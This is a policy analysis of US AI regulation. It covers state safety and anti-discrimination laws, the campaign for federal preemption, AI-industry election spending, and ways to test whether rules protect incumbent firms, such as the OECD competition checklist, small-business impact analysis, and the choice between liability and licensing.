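AI companies and researchers still pay attention to discrimination. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in technical documents about seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025, and in papers from leading AI conferences. Discrimination and hate speech were a primary concern in the company documents throughout. In the papers, these subjects and false information remained the two main safety topics, well ahead of malicious use. The search counted mentions, not money or effort, and neither set of documents shows what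 legislators were doing. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies attend to discrimination partly because existing law forbids it, which is a reason to keep such laws.

The legislative record is more mixed. Colorado acted on discrimination more than a year before California passed SB 53, but Colorado's original law did not last, while SB 53 has. Believers in the diversion theory could cite this sequence. But the best-documented opposition to the anti-discrimination bills came from business associations, software companies and, in Colorado, leading Democrats, and nobody has shown that concern about catastrophe cost the bills any votes. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it even directed attention away from catastrophe and towards state rules on matters such as bias in hiring.

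The usual reply is that legislatures can regulate both. The EU's AI Act sets one group of duties for hiring software and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The two kinds of rules compete for legislators' time, but they mostly apply to different companies. They can also share supporters. Public First, a political group that Anthropic helps to fund, supported the successful 2026 congressional campaigns of both Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's anti-discrimination law.

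### The campaign for federal preemption

The most direct way to block state AI laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium included no federal safety or anti-discrimination standard to replace them, so it was the preemption proposal closest to simple blocking. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that a second attempt, attached to another unrelated bill, also failed.

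President Trump then used his own powers, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up the task force against state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the offending laws, but in May 2026 National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed that work among several parts of the plan that had stalled.

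On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Its framework also covered popular subjects such as protecting children and preventing data centres from raising electricity prices. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the framework responded to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that it did not hold AI companies accountable. Policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) said that by May large technology firms were lobbying more heavily for a federal standard that would displace state laws.

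In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while letting them regulate how people use it. In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore have cost a company $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. Neither SB 53 nor New York's safety law requires audits, so the draft would have replaced state rules with stricter ones. However, the audit requirement would have expired with the freeze after three years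 unless Congress renewed it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers, for example by requiring employers to check their hiring software for bias. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override anti-discrimination laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the agency has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

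The November elections changed the prospects for all these plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a proposal that would change the FRONTIER Act's clause to "floor preemption", which lets more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

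Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. If federal law were a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline. If it were a floor, New York would keep its deadline, and the 15-day deadline would apply in states without a reporting law. A company that wants a single national rule would get it only from a ceiling, unless the federal rule were strict enough that no state wanted to exceed it.

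By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the 2025 moratorium is the most plausible case of capture among these proposals, because it would have removed protections without replacing them. But a legislator could have sincerely believed that most state AI laws do more harm than good. The moratorium also failed, so it was at most an attempt at capture.

### Would one federal rule help small firms?

Supporters of preemption say it would help small firms as well as large ones. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. He gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption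 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Schruers's claim follows from the economics of fixed costs. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in revenue sells hiring software in ten states, and complying with each state's law costs it $30,000 a year. It pays $300,000, or 15 percent of its revenue. Replacing the state laws with a single federal law that costs $50,000 a year would reduce that to 2.5 percent. The savings would be negligible for a vendor with revenue in the billions.

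CCIA has published a much larger estimate, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure doesn't support the argument about small firms, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. Companies have to obey only the enacted laws, and many of those won't apply to a given start-up.

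The start-up's problem is a reason for uniform rules but not for weak ones. Butler, who spoke on the same panel, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. That could give the start-up most of its savings without removing job applicants' protections. However, a strict federal rule would cost more than a mild one and would also apply in states that now have no law.

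Whether preemption helps small firms also depends on which state laws Congress displaces. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose no requirements on a company far below their computing thresholds, so overriding them would save the hiring start-up nothing. The FRONTIER Act would mainly relieve frontier developers, while leaving states free to write different rules for the start-up's customers. A preemption bill meant to help small firms would have to cover state rules on hiring, lending and consumer chatbots, which are the most likely to apply to them.

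A single rule also has a drawback, because a mistake in it affects every state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the panel that states can test different approaches and show Congress what works. He also opposed a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His bill, which he withdrew in 2026 and plans to reintroduce, would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

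### Money in the 2026 elections

Several groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections to influence who writes AI laws. The largest one opposing state regulation was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates). Its biggest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, along with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC's non-profit arm, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt the White House's preemption framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*.

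On the other side, Public First Action supported candidates who wanted more oversight. Scripps News reports in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that the group had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic. Meta created its own groups for state elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised or announced | $125 million | $80 million | $65 million announced, of which $20 million for California |
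| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | No total established |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 | Not applicable, since they targeted state contests |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the election, provides the spending and results, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) provides Meta's figures. Leading the Future gave the $125 million figure for its whole network in 2025, but its main committee's filing for the period showed only $50.3 million raised directly, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

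Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 candidates each have a 95 percent chance of winning, 38 will win on average without any help. The two largest networks also spent mainly on primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis of federal records cited by HR NEWS.

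The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", but the side that spent less won, so spending alone can't explain the result. The contest also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

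Donors did not always get the policies they wanted, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. It also supported Obernolte in his primary, praising "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Obernolte wrote a preemption bill, but his June draft would have required OpenAI to undergo audits twice a year.

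A group that wants to stop legislation needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so 41 senators can block an AI law that a majority supports. The same rule protects state laws from preemption by Congress.

Anthropic's $40 million deserves as much suspicion as Brockman's money. The company might gain from rules that burden its competitors, or from looking more responsible than them. But it was supporting politicians who want to regulate companies like itself. Whether their proposals favour Anthropic depends on the thresholds and duties they contain.

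### Officials with money in AI

Some officials who opposed AI regulation also had money in the industry. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that President Trump's family business has become increasingly tied to the AI boom, and that he has neither put his assets in a blind trust nor stopped trading stocks. At the same time, he was resisting calls to slow AI development.

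The New York Times, which examined Sacks's holdings most closely, counted 708 technology investments held by him and his firm, Craft Ventures, including 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo. He had already sold some investments, but his public filings did not make it entirely clear what he had given up, according to *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*. The count is only a rough guide to his financial interest, because almost any software company can claim a tie to AI and the number doesn't show how much each stake is worth.

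A spokesperson for Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and Sacks could also point to his ethics waivers. But Kathleen Clark, the ethics scholar who called the waivers a sham, told Michigan Public that they amounted to a promise not to prosecute him for actions that would normally violate the criminal conflict-of-interest law. A waiver can make his conduct lawful, but it does not remove his financial interest.

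When Sacks left his White House post in March, he said he would continue to help advance the preemption framework, and he was still a partner at Craft, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. A fund with hundreds of stakes in AI companies could well gain if states lost the power to regulate their products. That possible gain is a good reason to check his claims about state laws, but it doesn't make them false.

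Anthropic's claims need the same checking, and neither side's claims hold up completely. Sacks's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is plausible for a start-up that sells hiring software in many states, but much weaker when applied to California's and New York's safety laws. Dario Amodei overstated SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Readers can check both men's claims against the statutes without knowing what either man owns.

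## How policymakers test the claim

Governments have tools to test whether a proposed rule would protect established firms, but officials who warn of that danger have rarely used them. Between September 2024 and December 2025, a president, a vice president and two governors publicly explained their positions on AI rules. Some argued that rules favour incumbents or hurt start-ups, and others said almost nothing about competition between firms, but none cited a study of that competition.

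### Vance, Trump, Newsom and Hochul on competition

Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, stated the capture argument most directly. He told other governments that those who demand the most aggressive regulation very often "already have an incumbent advantage in the market" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). When a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

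That is a good question, but Vance had already answered it earlier in the speech, when he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". His only support was a remark that Europe's data protection law burdens smaller firms with endless legal costs, and that some firms block European users to avoid it. He gave no source, although Johnson and colleagues had found that Google and Facebook gained market share when the law took effect. His description of who asks for regulation fits Sam Altman's call for licences in 2023, but not the fight over SB 1047, a bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed six months before the speech.

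Vance also promised to keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". He didn't explain whether this meant lighter rules for small firms or the same rules for everyone, which would still burden small firms more than large ones.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 made a narrower claim, without citing evidence, that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Priebe and Riley (2026), in *Colorado's AI Reset*, quote the order's claim that Colorado's anti-discrimination law would make AI systems "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That objection is unrelated to competition. Priebe and Riley think federal pressure hastened Colorado's rewrite, which dropped the duties the order had most directly criticised.

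Before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had heard Andreessen Horowitz and others argue that the bill would serve incumbents, but he didn't adopt that argument. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A bill that met this objection would have covered more small developers, whom many of the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect. Newsom insisted that regulation be based on "empirical evidence and science", but offered no evidence that SB 1047 would curtail innovation.

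A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also depends on model size and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) does not explain why he now accepted a rule based on size. The only concern he raised about companies' costs was that state and federal requirements might duplicate or contradict each other.

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a press release from the Office of the Governor of California, also reports that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies and 15.7 percent of American job postings in AI, and that Bay Area companies received more than half of global venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. These figures measure the size of the state's industry, which could do well on all of them even if two or three firms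 took nearly every customer. The funding figure is the most relevant to new companies, but it predates the law.

The release also mentions CalCompute, a consortium that will plan a public computing cluster. Cheap access to computing power could help a newcomer far more than relief from paperwork, but SB 53 only commissions a plan for the cluster.

Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* reports Newsom's view that the bill struck a balance by working with AI companies without "submitting to industry". Outsiders can't check this without the companies' correspondence with his office.

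When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it would hold the biggest developers accountable and give New York and California a common standard while the federal government failed to act. But she gave no evidence about whether the law would help or hurt companies trying to catch up.

### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to study how California should govern AI. Their working group's report is the most carefully argued of these official documents and cites more than 140 works. One of the three, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, also heads an AI start-up, World Labs, so she had an interest in how the state treats young companies.

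Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise the state to create opportunities for start-ups and avoid burdensome requirements that "unfairly support incumbent players". They cite no source for this warning. They also write, again without a source, that seat belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive against foreign ones. Even if true, this doesn't show whether new carmakers found it harder to enter the market.

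Their reasoning about costs is more useful. They argue that disclosure is fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. That is truer of established developers than of newcomers, as it is with safety frameworks.

A company pays for an incident report only when something goes wrong. Suppose each report takes $20,000 of staff time. A small developer with one reportable incident a year pays $20,000, while a large one with 50 pays $1 million. If incidents rise with the number of users, the cost is roughly proportional to a company's size, unlike the cost of writing a safety framework. But Bommasani and colleagues add that companies must be equipped to notice incidents, and a monitoring system is mostly a fixed cost.

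Disclosure can also help competitors. For example, if a data vendor has agreed to supply only one developer, a rule requiring developers to explain how they obtained their data could reveal the deal to competition authorities. SB 53 does not include such a rule.

The history of tobacco regulation in Bommasani and colleagues' report supports the opposite worry, that companies weaken rules. Cigarette makers lobbied for a single, mildly worded line of warning on each packet, and weaker federal rules then displaced stronger state efforts. The report documents this history much better than the danger to start-ups.

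### Formal tests of a rule's effect on competitors

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a Competition Assessment Toolkit for officials who are drafting or reviewing rules. It begins with a checklist of 15 questions in four groups, covering whether a rule would limit the number or range of suppliers, limit suppliers' ability to compete, reduce their incentive to compete, or limit customers' choices and information. If any answer is yes, officials are meant to analyse the effect in more depth and look for a less restrictive way to reach the same goal, but they don't have to reject the rule. Using the toolkit is voluntary, and neither California nor New York appears to have published such an assessment of its safety law.

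The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires US federal agencies to analyse how a rule they propose for public comment would affect small businesses, and to describe less costly alternatives. An agency can skip the analysis by certifying that the rule will not have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities".

In September 2024, the Commerce Department applied the Act to a proposed rule that would have required developers of very large models to report regularly on their training and safety tests. It estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report and expected none of them to be small. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

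The Act would be a poor test of whether a rule protects leading AI developers. The Act is meant to detect a burden on many small firms, but a rule could protect those developers by stopping a single strong challenger. The hypothetical laboratory Calder, with $20 million in revenue, could count as a small business because the federal limit for software publishers is $47 million. But one or two such laboratories are not a substantial number, so an agency could certify the rule and skip the analysis. A challenger with $600 million in revenue would not count as small, even if its main competitor were a hundred times larger.

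The Act also has large gaps in coverage, because it applies to federal agencies' rules but not to bills in Congress, executive orders or state laws. The December 2025 order and the FRONTIER Act therefore needed no small-business analysis. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on state AI laws probably didn't need one either, because agencies can issue policy statements without the formal procedure that triggers that analysis.

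The European Commission tests how its proposals would affect small and medium-sized firms, generally those with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in yearly sales. Officials identify the affected firms, consult them, estimate their costs and consider ways to reduce the burden. Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these would add 5 to 9 percent to the system's cost.

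The final Act gives smaller firms lower maximum fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The Commission's 2021 estimate covered only its own proposal. The EU's member states and Parliament added the duties for general-purpose models in later negotiations, so the estimate is of little use for judging the part of the law that matters most to frontier developers.

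State legislatures usually have less information. Their staff estimate what a bill will cost the state government, as Colorado's did for the new AI law, but they don't normally estimate what it will cost companies of different sizes or whether any company will stay out of the market as a result.

State agencies often have to do more analysis than legislatures. New York agencies must analyse how their rules affect small businesses, and California requires a full economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million a year. The $55 billion estimate for California's privacy law came from such an assessment, published more than a year after the legislature passed the law. New York's regulator may have to analyse how it divides the RAISE Act's fees among developers, although the legislature didn't have to analyse the Act itself.

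### The OECD checklist applied to two AI rules

The table applies eight of the OECD's questions, slightly shortened, to a reporting duty like SB 53's and to a requirement that an official body approve each frontier model before release.

| Would the rule... | Safety reporting | Pre-release approval |
|---|---|---|
| require a licence or authorisation to operate? | No | Yes |
| limit some types of supplier? | No | Possibly, developers of open-weight models |
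| significantly raise the cost of entry? | Unlikely, since training costs far more | Likely, through delay and the risk of refusal |
| set quality standards that favour some suppliers? | Not much, since developers write their own frameworks | Yes, if officials base the tests on incumbents' models |
| raise some suppliers' costs more than others'? | Somewhat, for a company new to compliance | Yes, for a company with no earlier model on sale |
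| create self-regulation or co-regulation? | Partly | Yes, if an industry-funded body runs the tests |
| exempt companies from competition law? | No | No, unless legislators add an exemption |
| limit customers' choice of supplier? | No | Yes, whenever officials block a model |

The reporting duty raises only two concerns, both mild. A company that has just crossed the threshold must pay set-up costs, and the duty involves some co-regulation, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices" and the leading companies do much to form that consensus. The OECD also worries about rules that make companies publish their prices or output, which can help them collude, but safety reports don't have to include either.

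Approval raises more concerns, and more serious ones. It also puts newcomers at a disadvantage that isn't on the checklist. A company with nothing on the market earns no money until the regulator approves its model, so it has a strong reason to exaggerate the model's safety. The regulator knows this and may distrust its test results. An established company can be more candid because it still has other products to sell if the regulator rejects one. Even an impartial regulator might therefore approve the incumbent's models more quickly.

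After so many "yes" answers, officials following the OECD's method would look for less restrictive alternatives, such as letting a developer release its model if the agency has not objected by a set deadline.

The checklist measures only harm to competition, so officials still have to weigh that harm against the catastrophes a rule might prevent. It also covers only proposals to adopt or keep a rule. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have passed the checklist easily, because it removed restrictions and added none. A government that relied on the checklist alone would miss companies that capture policy by blocking rules rather than adding them.

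### Who supplies evidence to regulators

To answer the OECD's questions, officials need facts about companies' costs and plans. Federal agencies get some of these facts from public comments. The November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues details what information each group supplies and finds that businesses supply less evidence than most other groups.

The researchers, at the University of Washington, began with 13,698 comments on 40 notices from ten federal agencies. All the notices had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They left out 10,452 comments under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and removed duplicates and mass campaigns. That left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited and checked the results against 4,813 citation passages marked by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment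 length and for differences between organisations and between notices.

For the same length of text, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. When businesses cited anything, it was usually a website.

Trade associations, which typically represent companies, cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did and government documents 2.3 times as often, so industry as a whole was not unprepared. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their experience while their associations supply the legal argument.

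The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do it more. Of the 779 organisations in this part of the analysis, 38 produced 55 percent of the self-citation. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An official who discounts only companies' evidence as self-serving would miss most of these 38 organisations.

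Counting citations is a crude way to measure evidence. The study left out reports attached as separate files, so a company that attached a consultant's analysis would seem to have offered little evidence. A company can also state its expected compliance costs without citing anything, and an agency needs that information most for a competition assessment. Tran and colleagues did not look at how commenters used their sources.

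Earlier research is divided on whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court.

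An agency could get better evidence by asking each company for the hours, outside fees and delays it expects, along with its revenue and headcount. The agency could then compare the burden on large and small firms. Companies would still have a reason to exaggerate, but the agency could check one company's figures against another's.

### What safeguards against capture cost

Legislators can write rules that make capture less likely or less damaging. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends matching a developer's duties to the capability of its models, so that heavy requirements apply only to the most capable ones. A coverage threshold does this roughly, but it exempts some dangerous models, as Newsom pointed out in his veto message.

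Fixed thresholds also become outdated, both because cheaper computing subjects smaller firms to them and because developers find new ways to improve models. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that many thresholds failed to capture the first reasoning models, which developers had improved in a new way after the initial training. Ball would rather regulate the leading companies as a whole than individual models. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. But that flexibility makes the law less predictable and gives companies a chance to lobby whenever officials reconsider it.

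Governments can also reduce the cost of compliance directly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests sandboxes for start-ups, free open-source compliance tools, and grants for academic and non-profit developers. If free software cut every company's compliance bill from $2 million to $500,000, the $1.5 million saved would be 7.5 percent of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue and 0.015 percent for one with $10 billion. Taxpayers would pay to build and update the software. A sandbox costs less, but it lets officials choose which start-ups get in.

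A review date forces legislators to reconsider a rule that may have begun to serve the companies it covers. If the law expires unless they renew it, however, its opponents only have to block renewal, which is usually easier than repealing a law. Legislators can ignore the reviewers' advice if the law stays in force by default, as SB 53 does after its yearly reviews. An expiry date therefore makes more sense for a rule that is likely to shut out competitors, such as pre-release approval, than for a reporting duty.

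Legislators could make influence easier to trace by adopting a rule that they publish any draft text outsiders give them. If this rule had existed in 2024, the public would have learned of Workday's model bill from its sponsors instead of from reporters. The rule would also have to cover governors' offices, where OpenAI says its lobbying succeeded. Publishing drafts costs little, but lobbyists could avoid the rule by making their suggestions over the phone.

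Disclosure doesn't help groups that lack the resources to take part. In 2025, Maryland legislators considered a bill to set up an AI working group with members from several industries, including real estate, e-commerce and biotechnology. EPIC (2025) and eight other groups objected that the working group had no representatives of workers, consumers, or civil rights and privacy groups. Legislators could easily have added seats, but members from small organisations also need time and expertise.

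California already has a way to pay for this kind of participation in utility regulation. Its Public Utilities Commission can order a utility to reimburse consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to a case, and the utility recovers the money from its customers. A similar scheme for AI rules could charge the largest developers. However, groups that relied on the money might avoid offending whoever decided which groups to pay.

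If policymakers relied on liability instead of approval, anyone could release a model, and courts would make the developer pay if its carelessness caused harm. The regulator would no longer have the power to keep a company out. That power can serve political ends as well as commercial ones, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that officials could use it to retaliate against laboratories that fall out of political favour.

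*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), citing the economist Steven Shavell, notes that the choice depends partly on who knows most about the danger. If developers understand their models better than officials do, liability lets them choose the most effective precautions. The drawback, again, is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a $50 million precaution would remove a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The precaution is well worth taking because it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. But if Calder were worth $2 billion, the precaution would save it only $20 million on average, giving it a financial reason to refuse.

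Customers may not be able to make vendors fix faults either. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* argues that when switching vendors is expensive, customers who discover a fault have little leverage, so the vendor has less reason to fix it.

Ball proposes a compromise in which developers could choose to have a government-licensed private body certify that they meet a high standard of care. In return, victims could not sue them under tort law when customers misused their models. Several certifiers would compete, so no single one could shut a company out. However, people harmed by a certified model might have nobody solvent to sue. Developers could also look for the most lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this.

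A legislature could instead keep liability and require every frontier developer to carry enough insurance to pay for a disaster. Calder would then have a reason to take the precaution, because its insurer could charge a higher premium if it didn't. But no company could release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it, and insurers with little data on AI disasters might prefer developers with a long record. Insurers would control entry to the market much as a licensing agency does, and a rejected newcomer might have no right to appeal.
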